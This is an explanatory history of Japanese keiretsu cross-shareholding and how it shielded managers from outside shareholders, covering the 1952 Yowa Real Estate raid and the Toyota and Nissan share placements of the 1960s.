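# Japanese keiretsu cross-shareholdings and the insulation of managers from outside shareholders

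## How reciprocal shareholdings give managers a majority of the votes

A keiretsu is a group of legally separate Japanese companies that own shares in one another, borrow from the same banks and trade among themselves, with no parent company that owns them all. The groups formed after the Second World War, once the Allied occupation had broken up the zaibatsu, the family-controlled business groups of the prewar economy. From the 1950s onward, large companies and banks bought small stakes in each other and kept them, often with little regard to the return. Together, these stakes often carried more than half the votes in a company, and managers with that much support could block a hostile takeover and disregard shareholders who disliked their results. Cross-shareholding peaked around 1990 and has declined since.

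In *Been There, Done That*, a history of Japanese corporate ownership, Morck and Nakamura (2004) divide the keiretsu into two kinds. A horizontal group joins companies from many industries around a bank; the six large ones were Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo, Fuyo, Sanwa and Dai-Ichi Kangyo. A vertical group joins suppliers and affiliates around one manufacturer. Toyota, for example, owned between 15% and 30% of each of its most important parts makers, and other Toyota companies held enough shares to bring the combined stake above half. The two kinds overlap. Toyota's president, for instance, also attended the Mitsui presidents' club, where the heads of that horizontal group's core companies met regularly. The clubs typically admitted one company per industry, so Sony may have stayed out of Mitsui's because Toshiba was already a member.

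Most large companies also had a main bank, the bank that lent them the most, usually owned some of their shares and led any rescue. The main bank organised the syndicate of lenders for a big borrower and took more than its share of the loss if the borrower defaulted. This definition does not fit every case, since Toyota regarded the Mitsui Bank as its main bank while owing no money to any bank.

Miwa and Ramseyer called the keiretsu a fable in 2002, doubting that the groups were real. Morck and Nakamura disagree, citing repeated bailouts of weak group companies while independent firms in similar trouble got none. This dispute has limited bearing on the question of votes, because stable, reciprocal shareholding was not confined to the groups. Gerlach (1997), in *Alliance Capitalism*, compared the largest Japanese and American companies and found that it was common to large Japanese firms in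 general, whether or not they belonged to a named group.

In a cross-shareholding, two or more companies own shares in each other. A stable shareholder is one that managers can expect to keep its shares and vote with them, whether or not the company owns shares in it. A life insurer owned by its policyholders, for example, has no shares to give in exchange but can be as dependable as any other stable shareholder. Oda notes in *Current State of Shareholder Activism in Japan* that the Corporate Governance Code of 2015 also applies the word "cross-shareholding" to one-way holdings. The distinction between reciprocal and one-way holdings matters because only reciprocal ones let a group create friendly votes without spending money. The stabilisation ratio is the percentage of a company's shares held by stable shareholders of either kind.

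### What outside shareholders can do

Franks, Mayer and Miyajima (2014), in *The Ownership of Japanese Corporations in the 20th Century*, define outside owners as investors whose sole interest is the financial return on their shares, such as mutual funds, pension funds and small individual investors. Inside owners also get a long-term business relationship, dealings that are not at arm's length, or a company to pass on to their heirs. The term "insider" therefore covers far more than managers, and includes shareholders such as a bank that lends to the company or a steelmaker that supplies it.

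The interests of inside and outside shareholders can conflict, since a supplier that owns shares may prefer a good contract to a good dividend, but they don't always. In the early 1920s the holding company of the Mitsubishi zaibatsu, an insider with 58% of Mitsubishi Mining, accepted a smaller dividend so that the other shareholders could keep receiving theirs in full.

An outside shareholder who thinks the managers are doing badly can sell. Selling to another small investor doesn't affect the managers' position, but a bidder who collects a majority can elect a new board, which can replace them. The shareholder can also keep the shares and vote against directors, speak, or propose a resolution at the general meeting. To propose a resolution, a shareholder must currently have held 1% of the votes, or 300 votes, for six months, according to ILN's *Establishing a Business Entity*, a lawyers'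 guide.

According to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, a simple majority at the general meeting elects directors and can remove them, unless the company's articles provide otherwise. Holders of a majority of the voting rights must be present, though the articles can lower that quorum to as little as one third. Otherwise, shareholders decide directly only on certain major actions, such as mergers and corporate splits. Those actions, and changes to the articles, need two thirds of the votes cast, so anyone with more than one third can block them.

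Friendly shareholders with more than half of the votes can decide who sits on the board. With more than a third, they can stop even a bidder that controls the board from merging the company into its own business.

### Twenty-seven companies

If each of 27 equal-sized companies owns 2% of every other, then the other 26 together hold 26 × 2% = 52% of any one company's shares, and outside shareholders hold the remaining 48%.

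Suppose each company has real assets (factories, stock, cash, less any debts) worth 48. It also has its shares in the other 26. Write V for the value of all the shares of one company. Since the companies are identical, 2% of each of 26 others is worth 0.52V, and so

V = 48 + 0.52V

0.48V = 48

V = 100

Each company is worth 100, of which 48 is real assets and 52 is shares in the group. Outside shareholders own 48% of each company, a claim worth 48, which equals the value of its real assets. Across all 27 companies, the real assets total 1,296, and so do the outsiders' holdings. The companies' shares have a total value of 2,700, but the other 1,404 consists of claims that the companies have on one another.

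Dividends work the same way. If each company earns 4.8 from its own business, receives 5.2 in dividends from the other group companies, and pays out all of it, its dividend is 10, of which 5.2 goes back to the group and 4.8 goes to outsiders. The outsiders therefore hold the entire economic interest in the group but lose every contested vote by 52 to 48.

Morck and Nakamura illustrate this double counting with two firms that each have ¥100 million of real assets and own half of each other. Each shows total assets of ¥200 million and income twice what its own operations earn.

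The managers of the other 26 companies vote the 52% block in any one company, so no president votes the block that protects his own job. Each president votes 2% of the shares in each of the other companies, and he has reason to expect that their presidents will support him if he supports them.

When group members hold 52% of the shares, a bidder who offers double the market price and persuades every outside shareholder to sell ends up with 48%, which is enough to block a merger but not to appoint a board. The outsiders have nothing left to sell, so the bidder has to buy from group members. If one member sells its 2%, the group's block falls to exactly half, and if a second sells, the block becomes a minority. The managers' control therefore depends on the members' refusal to sell, which the size of their holdings does not explain.

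### What the block costs

The cost depends on where the shares come from. For example, 27 companies might each have real assets of 48 and 48 shares, all held by outsiders and priced at 1. Each company then issues 52 new shares at the market price, two to each of the other 26. Issuing shares to a chosen buyer, instead of to existing shareholders in proportion to their holdings, is called a third-party allotment. Each company receives 52 for its new shares and pays 52 for shares in the others, so the payments cancel and no cash needs to leave the group. Each company now has 100 shares outstanding and total assets of 100, so the price is still 1. The outsiders' 48 shares are worth the same as before, but they now carry 48% of the votes instead of 100%.

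Buying existing shares from the public, by contrast, takes cash out of the group. If each company starts with real assets of 100 and spends 52 of them on shares in the other 26 companies, it reaches the same end point, with real assets of 48 and group shares of 52, but it has paid 52 in cash to the outsiders who sold. One-way holdings also cost money, because a life insurer that buys 5% of a company gets no payment back. Real blocks came from a mix of all these sources, so the costless case is a limiting case that no actual group matched.

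When outside shareholders cast fewer of their votes, friendly shareholders need a smaller stake to win. If b is the friendly stake and t is the fraction of the outsiders' votes that they cast, the friendly side wins an ordinary vote when b > t(1 − b), or equivalently when b > t/(1 + t). The same reasoning gives the stakes needed to block or pass a resolution that requires two-thirds of the votes.

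| Outsiders' votes cast | Friendly stake that wins an ordinary vote | Friendly stake that blocks a two-thirds vote | Friendly stake that carries a two-thirds vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | over 50% | over 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 75% | over 42.9% | over 27.3% | 60% |
| 50% | over 33.3% | over 20% | 50% |

If outside shareholders cast only half of their votes, about a third of the shares is enough to keep control of the board. The 27 companies, with 52%, could then approve a merger or amend the articles without any outside votes, since they would hold 52 of the 76 votes cast (68%). They also meet the quorum by themselves. Low turnout gives managers little protection against a serious bidder, though, because a bidder who has bought the outsiders' shares will vote all of them, so the top row is the relevant one for a hostile bid.

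### Why no single stake stands out

The law has kept individual shareholdings small. The Anti-Monopoly Law of 1947 banned holding companies and limited a bank to 5% of another company's shares. Industrial companies could not own shares in each other until 1949. A 1953 amendment raised the bank limit to 10%, and it returned to 5% in 1987. According to The Global Legal Post, the present rules in principle limit a bank to 5% of the votes in another company and an insurer to 10%. A company also loses its votes in any shareholder that owns a quarter or more of it, which is a further obstacle to large reciprocal stakes.

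If each shareholder owns 5%, it takes eleven to form a majority. A bank that wanted to protect a client therefore needed other shareholders to join it, and the main banks often organised them. The ownership limits did less to restrain the banks' influence as lenders. Morck and Nakamura think that, for most practical purposes, the limits never stopped a bank intent on exercising power over a client, particularly one in financial distress.

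The block is hard to see in ordinary statistics because each stake is small. Economists usually measure ownership concentration by adding up the three or five largest holdings, or by looking for any shareholder with more than 5%. In the 27-company example, the five largest group holdings total 10% and no group member is near 5%, so the company appears to have no controlling shareholder.

Franks and colleagues met the same problem in real data. They followed a sample of large companies, drawn from the hundred biggest by assets in 1937 or 1955, through the rest of the century. In 1990 the five largest shareholders of these companies held 26.8% on average, against 36% in a British study of the same year. By that yardstick Japanese ownership was the more dispersed. But when they sorted all the shares by type of owner, insiders had 62.6%:

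| Type of owner, 1990 | Average share |
|---|---|
| Banks and other financial institutions (estimate) | 32.2% |
| Non-financial companies | 21.3% |
| Insurance companies | 9.1% |
| Individuals | 21.1% |
| Investment trusts | 8.1% |
| Foreign investors | 6.1% |
| Securities houses | 2.1% |

The first three rows are the insiders. The figure for banks is a maximum, because company filings group banks with insurers and investment trusts, and the researchers could subtract only the holdings they could identify. As they point out, the insider category is also broader than cross-shareholding, since it includes every bank, insurer and company that held shares, even those that would have accepted a good offer. The 62.6% total is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the friendly block in the sample's average company.

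Gerlach seems to find the opposite on concentration, reporting that shareholding in large Japanese firms was about twice as concentrated as in large American ones. The result depends heavily on which firms are compared. Gerlach's data cover the top ten holders of the 200 largest industrial firms and 50 largest financial institutions in each country, and the very largest American companies tend to have especially scattered shareholders. Two other differences in the data are more directly relevant to the votes, as Japanese holdings were about four times as stable as American ones and seven times as likely to be reciprocal.

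### Families, scattered shareholders and groups

A family pyramid also gives its owner control of more votes than the owner has paid for, but it does so by arranging companies in layers. In Morck and Nakamura's stylised zaibatsu, the family owns a little over half of the top company, which owns a little over half of each company in the next layer, and so on down. The family controls a majority of the votes at every level, although its claim on profits is about a half at the top, a quarter one layer down and a sixteenth three layers down. Outside shareholders are as powerless here as in the 27 companies, but the managers are not safe, because the family has a fortune at stake and can dismiss any of them.

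When a company's shares are widely scattered, its managers answer to no large owner and can run it largely as they please from day to day. They can still lose control, because a bidder can buy up the shares and a dissident can ask the other shareholders for their votes.

The horizontal group removed both dangers, and Morck and Nakamura conclude that its top managers were better insulated from shareholders than those of even the most widely held company. The managers did not need personal wealth to achieve this, since their own shareholdings round to zero in the 1990 sample of Franks and colleagues. They were insulated only from outsiders, however, and in the 27-company example the other 26 presidents could agree to remove a colleague at any time.

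A vertical group is closer to a pyramid. Toyota held a large stake in each of its suppliers, which protected their managers from outside investors but left them exposed to pressure from Toyota itself. The horizontal groups had pyramids too, since many of their core companies controlled listed subsidiaries. Only the core companies at the top held shares in each other. In 1990 these few companies, the members of the six presidents' clubs, had about 15% of the total assets of Japan's listed companies and owned 26% of all listed shares.

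Japanese statistics of the 1990s often included what Oda calls a company's "stability rate", defined as the percentage of its shares held by friendly shareholders who will not sell against the company's wishes, whatever the economic benefit. In company data for 1998, the rate was almost 70% in some cases.

Unlike holders of 52%, stable shareholders with more than two thirds of the votes can approve a merger or change the articles even if every other shareholder objects. A bidder who buys all the other shares still cannot block either decision. The companies near 70% were extreme cases, and the average was already falling by then. In the sample of Franks and colleagues, the insiders' share fell from 62.6% in 1990 to 52.4% in 2000 and 43.7% in 2009, while foreign investors' share rose from 6.1% to 19.5%.

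## The 1952 raid on Yowa Real Estate and the Mitsubishi companies' response

In the late 1940s the managers of large Japanese companies had no block of friendly shareholders. The Allied occupation held the zaibatsu partly responsible for the war and broke them up by taking their shares and selling them to the public. Starting in August 1946, a government body called the Holding Company Liquidation Commission took over the shares of 83 holding companies and of 56 members of ten zaibatsu families. It paid in ten-year government bonds, which inflation soon made almost worthless. According to Masuo's history of Japanese share ownership, *日本の株式所有の歴史的構造（２）*, the authorities had shares with a face value of ¥18.4 billion to sell, including shares that taxpayers had handed over in place of cash and shares from other liquidations. This was about 42% of Japan's share capital at the end of 1946.

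The Commission wrote its rules of sale to stop anyone from building a new empire. A company's employees had first choice of its shares, the old families could not buy, and nobody could use the sales to build a stake of more than 1%. Morck and Nakamura report that individuals held about 70% of a typical company in 1949 and 1950, but the stock exchanges' figures, which Masuo reproduces, show individuals' share falling from 69.1% in fiscal 1949 to 61.3% a year later.

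The break-up also made shares cheap. Zaibatsu companies had owned large stakes in one another and in their own parents (affiliates held 59% of the Mitsubishi holding company, for example), and the authorities sold these stakes too. In the 27-company example, if the state took the group shares without real compensation and sold them to the public, outsiders would hold all 100 shares of each company. Those shares would be backed only by the company's real assets of 48, so the price would fall from 1 to 0.48. War damage and many new share issues pushed prices down further. When the stock exchanges reopened in May 1949, a raider could therefore buy shares cheaply, and few companies had a large shareholder who might resist.

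The occupation left the banks almost untouched. By 1948 the Cold War had shifted American policy towards rebuilding Japan's economy, and the occupation dropped its plans to reorganise the banks. Mitsubishi Bank had to use another name for a few years, but it kept its business and customers.

### The raid

Marunouchi is the office district between Tokyo Station and the Imperial Palace. Before the war the Mitsubishi holding company owned most of the district's red-brick office buildings, and a subsidiary, Mitsubishi Estate, ran them. When the holding company dissolved in January 1950, these properties went to two new companies, Yowa Real Estate and Kanto Real Estate. Mitsubishi Estate had the modern buildings, but it now rented the land under several of them from the two new companies.

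Yowa owned about 86,500 square metres of land, more than half of which it leased out, and a smaller amount of office space. Occupation forces had requisitioned 63.3% of its buildings, a far higher proportion than at the other two companies, and its rent per square metre was about half of Mitsubishi Estate's. Morck and Nakamura give a market price of ¥240 per share before the raid, which valued Yowa's 720,000 shares at about ¥173 million. That equalled about fourteen months of building rents at the rate it was collecting by the spring of 1953. The occupation ended in April 1952, so a buyer could also hope for better rents once the troops moved out.

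Kikkawa's *高度成長期の三菱地所と三井不動産*, a comparison of Mitsubishi Estate and Mitsui Real Estate, gives the fullest account of what followed and quotes at length from Mitsubishi Estate's 1993 company history. When rumours of heavy buying began, Yowa's president, Kohei Kitahara, went to the president of Yamaichi Securities, the company's main broker, who advised selling 5,000 shares, which should calm the market. The Yowa side sold 3,000, and the buyers took them. The price passed ¥1,000 and reached ¥1,600 on 3 September 1952.

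By then a group around Kyujiro Fujitsuna held 150,000 to 160,000 shares, or 21% to 22% of the company. One member of the group was a well-known sokaiya, a person who makes a living by threatening companies with trouble at their shareholders' meetings to extract money from them. According to Morck and Nakamura, the raider also demanded seats on Yowa's board.

Mitsubishi Bank led the Mitsubishi companies' discussions of how to respond. Some wanted to fight the raiders to the end, while others wanted to buy the shares back. Among the raiders, some only wanted to drive up the price and sell at the top, while others meant to take over the company. The Mitsubishi side won over those who wanted a profit, which settled the argument in favour of buying. Mitsubishi Bank lent money to the group's companies, and each bought 10,000 Yowa shares at ¥1,600. Together they spent about ¥250 million.

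Buying a threatening stake in order to sell it back at a premium is known as greenmail. If the earlier share price was ¥240, the premium made up 85% of what the Mitsubishi companies paid. This was an expensive way to build a friendly block of shares, since the cash left the group for good. But the companies did not resell the shares. In April 1953 Yowa, Kanto and Mitsubishi Estate merged, and the buyers became stable shareholders of the enlarged Mitsubishi Estate. According to its company history, a series of later share issues allowed the company to repay the favour. The buyers probably received new shares at face value, well below the market price, since the group's companies raised most of their capital this way in the 1950s and 1960s.

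### Where the accounts differ

In Morck and Nakamura's account, the raider has a different name and a larger stake. He is Kyujiro Fujinami, a former guard at the Tokyo Stock Exchange, who had bought 250,000 shares. In a third version, from The Shashi's *Split into three by the dissolution of the zaibatsu*, eight companies pay a little over half as much per share. The Shashi is a website that compiles corporate histories partly by machine.

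| | Raiders' stake | Price paid per share | Buyers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company history, in Kikkawa | 150,000–160,000 (21–22%) | ¥1,600 | Mitsubishi companies, 10,000 shares each | About ¥250 million |
| Morck and Nakamura | 250,000 (35%) | ¥1,600 | Mitsubishi Bank and other group companies | Not given (¥400 million at this price) |
| The Shashi | Not given | Over ¥800 | Eight group companies | Several hundred million yen |

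Only the company history's numbers are consistent with each other. At ¥1,600 a share, 150,000 to 160,000 shares would cost ¥240 million to ¥256 million, and if each buyer took 10,000 shares, there would have been about fifteen buyers. Eight companies buying 10,000 each would have recovered only about half of the stake. The raider's name, 藤綱, is read Fujitsuna, so "Fujinami" is probably an error, and the figure of 250,000 shares may come from confusion with the ¥250 million.

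A 35% stake would have let the raiders veto the merger with Mitsubishi Estate under a two-thirds rule, however many other shareholders voted, but a stake of 21% or 22% would have been enough only at a poorly attended meeting.

The company history is not neutral, though, because it relies on the memory of Otoichi Nakata, who headed general affairs at Mitsubishi Estate during the raid and later became its president. By his account, Mitsubishi Estate's leaders worked desperately for a solution while the managers of Yowa and Kanto failed to see how serious matters were, and nobody from Yowa gives the other side.

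### Why Yowa could not buy the shares itself

Article 210 of the Commercial Code prohibited a company from buying its own shares, so Yowa could not pay the raiders greenmail itself. Mitsubishi Estate was also an awkward buyer, because the Anti-Monopoly Law barred companies from owning shares in a competitor and both companies rented out offices in Marunouchi. Mitsubishi Bank could hold at most 36,000 Yowa shares under the 5% limit on bank shareholdings, less than a quarter of the raiders' stake. That left the group's other companies, which made steel, glass or chemicals and did not compete with Yowa.

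Four years earlier they could not have helped either, because industrial companies were still banned from owning shares. The ban was relaxed in June 1949 because companies needed to issue new shares to repair their finances just as the state was selling off the zaibatsu holdings, not because of raiders. In October 1948 the Fair Trade Commission, which enforces the law, told the occupation authorities that individuals would have to absorb most of ¥85 billion of securities, which households living in poverty could not do. Companies were the obvious alternative buyers. The Commission promised to take care that the change would not bring the zaibatsu back.

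After 1949 an industrial company could own shares in another unless the two were competitors, the purchase would substantially reduce competition, or the buyer used unfair methods. Purchases no longer needed advance approval, and only larger companies had to report their holdings, which they did twice a year. The ban on owning competitors did little to restrict a group whose members mostly worked in different industries. Masuo cites stock exchange figures showing that non-financial companies' share of the market rose from 5.6% in fiscal 1949 to 11.0% in fiscal 1950.

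The banks used the higher limit they gained in 1953. Ten years later Mitsubishi Bank owned 8.10% of Mitsubishi Petrochemical, 5.31% of the camera maker Nippon Kogaku (now Nikon) and 5.20% of the trading company Mitsubishi Corporation, all above the old limit.

Before they had friendly shareholders to rely on, many managers had tried to protect themselves by secretly breaking the ban on companies holding their own shares. Masuo describes several methods. Companies lent employees the money to buy shares, or had an understanding with directors who held them. Brokers lent their names, so that the register listed a securities firm as the holder of shares the company really held. Some banks took shares temporarily, on condition that the company buy them back or place deposits with the bank. The Fair Trade Commission complained in 1955 that many banks and companies were getting around the law in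 such ways. Nobody knows how many shares this involved, but it means that the official figure for individual ownership in fiscal 1949, 69.1%, overstates how dispersed ownership really was.

### Mitsui Real Estate and Shirokiya

Mitsui Real Estate tried the hidden method, and it went badly. When the state sold the company's shares to the public in September 1949, managers kept back about 30% to prevent a raid. The company would have broken Article 210 by holding the shares itself, and the ban on holding companies by setting up another company to hold them. The managers therefore chose two of Mitsui Real Estate's directors and the president of an affiliated company to hold the shares.

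The president of the affiliate had close ties to the firm Nanpo Kogyo, and the holders used that firm's books to account for the shares. As a result, the shares, which were meant to keep Mitsui Real Estate out of outsiders' hands, ended up with its partner's creditors as security for large loans unrelated to the company. Mitsui Real Estate had to recover the shares from one lender after another and then place them with other Mitsui companies. Hideo Edo, who became the company's president in November 1955, led the effort, which took until about 1959.

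Kikkawa thinks the affair seriously held back Mitsui Real Estate because it made borrowing for its real business difficult. Edo later recalled that after the war Tokyo had been full of burnt-out sites that the company could have bought but did not. In April 1953 Mitsui Real Estate had only about a third as much floor space as the newly merged Mitsubishi Estate. Strict limits on property loans during the occupation also contributed to this gap, and Mitsui had been the smaller landlord from the start. Morck and Nakamura list Mitsui Real Estate among the companies that faced hostile bids in these years, but the damage Kikkawa describes came from the company's own defence.

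Shirokiya, a Tokyo department store about three hundred years old, had no group to turn to for help. Hideki Yokoi had grown rich by trading with the occupation headquarters and, allegedly, on the black market. In 1953 he bought more than 40% of Shirokiya's shares, called a general meeting and won control of the board. A holder of 40% wins an ordinary vote if the other shareholders cast less than two thirds of their votes, which is likely when ownership is scattered. The company sued, and four days later Yokoi lost control. He asked Keita Goto, the head of the railway and retail group Tokyu, to mediate, and Shirokiya eventually passed to Tokyu. In 1960 Yokoi wrote that without his intervention the store would have become third-rate or closed.

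The court case stopped Yokoi, but Shirokiya did not regain its independence. Yowa also lost its independence when it merged with the rest of Mitsubishi's property business. However, its land stayed with the group, and the merged company's shareholders were not hostile to its managers and did not want to sell their shares.

### From a rescue to a permanent block

According to Morck and Nakamura, the Yowa affair is thought to have shown the heads of the old zaibatsu companies that they could avoid greenmail altogether by having each company own a little of every other, so that no raider could collect enough shares to be worth paying off. The presidents of the Mitsubishi companies could discuss this at the Friday lunches they had held since June 1946. Hamabuchi (1985), in *三菱グループ｢金曜会｣の株式投資(1)*, a study of the group's shareholdings, dates the formal Friday Club only to about 1954 and finds the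 circumstances of its founding unclear.

Economists dispute whether defence was the main reason for cross-shareholding in general, but the Mitsubishi companies' stakes in one another did grow after the raid. In *日本の株式所有の歴史的構造（４）*, a later part of the same history, Masuo calculates the percentage of the member companies' combined shares that other members held. It was 9.57% in 1954, 14.68% in 1961, 19.14% in 1963 and 25.85% in 1973. The last two figures use the club's 1973 membership, so some of the rise between 1961 and 1963 may come from a change in the list of companies. Mitsui's figure was almost as high as Mitsubishi's in 1954, at 8.91%, but had reached only 9.33% by 1963.

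The holdings were far from evenly spread. In 1963 four financial institutions accounted for two thirds of the Mitsubishi total:

| Holder | Share of all members' stock, 1963 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Mitsubishi Trust Bank | 4.31% | 2.14% |
| Meiji Life | 3.20% | 4.93% |
| Mitsubishi Bank | 2.90% | 4.53% |
| Tokio Marine (insurance) | 2.44% | 3.35% |
| All other members | 6.29% | 10.90% |
| Total | 19.14% | 25.85% |

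The trust bank's 1963 figure includes shares that it held for investment funds, which makes the group look somewhat stronger than it was. The bank and the insurers owned stakes in nearly every member, and nearly every industrial member owned shares in the bank or the trust bank. The industrial companies held many very small stakes in one another. The largest industrial holder in 1963, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had 1.20% of the members' combined stock. By 1973 the largest holder of all was Meiji Life, a mutual insurer that owned shares in other members but had none for them to own. The shareholdings among the 27 companies therefore centered on a few financial institutions.

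A 26% holding also fell well short of a majority. Other group members held more than half the shares of only two companies, Mitsubishi Petrochemical and Mitsubishi Plastics, and in 1963 they held just 7% of the brewer Kirin and 6% of Mitsubishi Electric. With 26% of the votes, a group wins an ordinary resolution on its own only if the remaining shareholders cast fewer than about 35% of theirs. That might be enough at a quiet annual meeting, but against a bidder who was buying up the other shares, managers would have needed support from shareholders outside the group.

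Some of the growth probably came from shares that were already in friendly hands. In Hamabuchi's figures for the Friday Club companies, individuals' share of the stock fell only from 49% in 1954 to 45% in 1969, while securities firms' share fell from 12% to 1%. Brokers had been the usual nominees for companies that secretly held their own shares, and Masuo argues that managers moved such shares to stable shareholders once the law allowed it. Individuals' share fell more sharply after 1969, to 25% by 1982.

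Hamabuchi also tracks the percentage of each company owned by holders of at least 100,000 shares. At Mitsubishi Bank it rose from 11.1% in 1951 to 69.0% in 1959, and at Mitsubishi Corporation from 8.1% to 61.4%. These increases exaggerate the change because the companies' total number of shares grew about tenfold in the same years, making 100,000 shares a much smaller stake. The later figures for Mitsubishi Estate are more informative. The group's holding in the company it had rescued fell from 26.20% in 1963 to 19.02% in 1973, yet holders of at least 100,000 shares owned 52.2% in 1969 and 72.2% in 1981. By then, most of the large blocks in Mitsubishi Estate must have belonged to institutions and companies outside the Friday Club.

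## Toyota and Nissan place their shares with friendly holders, 1964 to 1973

Franks and colleagues report that, excluding insurers, insiders such as banks and business partners held 31.8% of Toyota's shares and 27.9% of Nissan's in 1964. By 1969, insiders held 61.6% and 60.8%. A stock market collapse had left many shares with temporary holders, and managers found permanent owners for them just as Japan began to admit foreign capital.

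### The crash and the two rescue bodies

Both carmakers had grown by selling new shares. Toyota did so six times between 1955 and 1964 and Nissan almost every year, and each company's paid-in capital grew more than twentyfold. Existing shareholders could buy the new shares first, at face value, but the issues came so often that many households could not keep paying for them. Securities firms bought the surplus and put it into investment trusts, funds that they managed and sold to small savers. According to Franks and colleagues, the firms' dealers often bought a stock before recommending it to the public. At the beginning of the 1960s the trusts held more than 10% of the market.

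Weinstein (1996), in *Foreign Direct Investment and Keiretsu*, reports that the average share price on the main section of the Tokyo exchange fell by 27% between April and December 1963. Savers withdrew their money from the trusts, which sold shares to pay them, and prices fell further.

In January 1964 fourteen banks and four securities firms founded the Japan Joint Securities Corporation to buy shares, hold them until the market recovered and then sell them. It borrowed from banks and, indirectly, from the Bank of Japan. Masuo reports that it bought 1.62 billion shares for ¥190 billion that year, mostly from investment trusts. This was not enough, and in January 1965 the exchange's member firms set up the Japan Securities Holding Association. The association, also funded with central bank money, bought another 2.12 billion shares for ¥233 billion directly from the trusts and brokers. The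 Bank of Japan separately lent ¥28 billion to rescue Yamaichi Securities, which had been Yowa's broker in 1952.

Together, Joint Securities and the Holding Association acquired about 5% of all listed equity. They held larger stakes in fast-growing companies because the trusts had favoured those, including 8.3% of Toyota and 9.4% of Nissan. Joint Securities, which intended to sell its shares, was Toyota's largest shareholder in May 1967. A list published by Toyota shows it with 37.7 million shares, ahead of Toyoda Automatic Loom Works, the company from which the carmaker had grown, with 32 million.

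### Where the shares went

Selling everything on the open market would have pushed prices down again, so both rescue bodies looked for buyers who would keep the shares. The managers of the issuing companies wanted such buyers too. Masuo reports that the Holding Association planned to place each company's shares with banks, life insurers and affiliates in line with the company's wishes, or to sell them to the company's directors and employees. Securities firms competed to arrange the placements.

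Joint Securities made its first sales in December 1965, when it had to reduce three holdings that exceeded the antitrust limit of 10%. Those companies' main banks bought the excess. Most of its other sales came in 1968 and 1969. In October 1968 it sold ¥18.2 billion of shares after a rush of large requests. The three big carmakers were prominent among the companies whose shares it placed in those months.

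| Buyer | Joint Securities (% of shares sold) | Holding Association (% of value sold) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 12.8% | 34.2% |
| Life insurers | 8.5% | 18.2% |
| Affiliated companies | 22.7% | 17.0% |
| Issuing company's directors and employees | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Individual investors | Not given | 21.5% |
| Other known buyers | 11.0% | 4.6% |
| Sold on the market, buyer unknown | 41.0% | None |

The Holding Association's column covers the ¥241 billion of shares that came from investment trusts. The association also held ¥50 billion of shares from brokers, which it sold back to them. The column's figure for individuals is too high, because perhaps half of that category consisted of small financial institutions, funds and foreigners.

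Estimates differ on how many of the shares sold by Joint Securities and the Holding Association went to friendly holders. Franks and colleagues say that insiders bought 37.2% of the shares the two sold, or 52.2% counting insurers. Weinstein, using a history of the Finance Ministry, says that 90% of the shares sold by Joint Securities and 75% of those sold by the Holding Association went to corporations. Masuo's breakdown makes the 75% figure plausible. The 90% figure would be right only if corporations had bought nearly all of the shares whose buyers Joint Securities could not identify.

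Few of these sales created reciprocal holdings between industrial companies. The Holding Association sold 1.78 billion shares from the trusts, and Masuo counts 57 million of them, about 3%, as part of such holdings. For example, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Isuzu each bought 5 million of the other's shares, and Nissan bought 3 million shares in the steelmaker Nippon Kokan, which bought 2 million of Nissan's. The count excludes banks, and industrial companies owned many of the banks' shares. Even so, somebody paid cash for most of the new friendly votes, whereas the payments cancel in the 27-company example.

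The life insurers were reluctant buyers. They asked the Holding Association to limit their purchases to about ¥2 billion a month, but it went far over that amount because it wanted to avoid leaving too much with the banks. Large insurers were already among the leading shareholders of most big companies and felt obliged to buy in proportion. Fuji Bank bought eagerly, taking 4.0% of the trusts' shares, more than any other city bank. Masuo thinks it saw a chance to tie the companies of its Fuyo group together.

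### The opening to foreign capital

In April 1964 Japan joined the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, and agreed to remove its controls on foreign investment gradually. It did so in five stages between July 1967 and April 1973. Under the first stage a foreign investor could buy up to 5% of an existing Japanese company without special permission, and all foreigners together could buy up to 15%. By the fourth stage, in August 1971, the limits had risen to 10% and 25%. The fifth stage abolished the limits for most industries.

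Before 1973, no foreign company could take a majority stake in an established Japanese company without the Japanese government's approval, whatever the other shareholders wanted. The government considered the car industry too weak for early competition and delayed opening it to foreign investment until April 1971, according to *資本自由化期における自動車産業の再編成* (2008), a study of the industry's reorganisation. Managers who sought friendly shareholders in 1966 or 1967 were preparing for a future change in the rules.

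They had reason to expect those rules soon. In September 1967 American officials asked Japan to speed up the opening, and a delegation from the American car industry planned to visit in December. *Section 2. Motorization and Liberalization of Trade and Capital*, from Toyota's official history, describes this as an intensifying "onslaught of foreign capital" that forced Japanese carmakers to become larger and more competitive.

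### How the two carmakers built their blocks

Toyota began placing its shares with friendly holders in 1966. It first placed about half of its shares, mainly with financial institutions, and then turned to steelmakers and to the parts makers in its suppliers' association. By 1967 it claimed a stabilisation ratio (the proportion of its shares in friendly hands) of just over 60% and was aiming for 70%. It had placed roughly 100 million shares in less than a year.

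Its chairman, Taizo Ishida, did not think this made the company safe. In remarks from 1967 that Masuo quotes, Ishida said that even financial institutions were not fully stable shareholders. Toyota had therefore asked them to give notice if they needed to sell, so that Toyota group companies could buy the shares. The group had kept some buying capacity in reserve because, Ishida said, Toyota could ultimately rely on nobody else.

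The 27 companies would lose their majority if two of them sold their 2% stakes to a bidder. His request addressed this weakness, because if each member warned the others before selling, one of them could buy the shares and keep the block the same size. This was also an easier promise to make than never selling, since a bank that needed money could still sell its shares. But the rest of the group had to have cash available whenever a member wanted to sell.

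In August 1966 Nissan merged with another carmaker, Prince, a deal that sped up the regrouping of the whole industry, according to Toyota's history. The merger left Nissan holding some of its own shares, which it placed with financial institutions and large trading partners. Nissan said its stabilisation ratio rose from just under 60% in September 1966 to nearly 65%. City banks had also agreed to take the Nissan shares that the rescue bodies would eventually release, and Nissan expected these to bring the ratio to 72% or 73%.

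Those claims are hard to reconcile with the 27.9% that Franks and colleagues find for 1964, even allowing for two years' growth. A company could count any shareholder it trusted as stable, including a securities firm or an individual, while the researchers counted by type of owner. With insurers included, the researchers' figures are closer to the companies' own by the end of the decade, rising between 1964 and 1969 from 34% to 65% for Toyota and from 30% to 71% for Nissan.

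The shares held by the government's rescue bodies can explain only part of this growth. Those bodies held 8.3% of Toyota and 9.4% of Nissan. Even if insiders had bought all of those shares, they would have supplied somewhat less than a third of the rise at each company, based on the figures that exclude insurers. The rest must have come from other sellers and from new shares.

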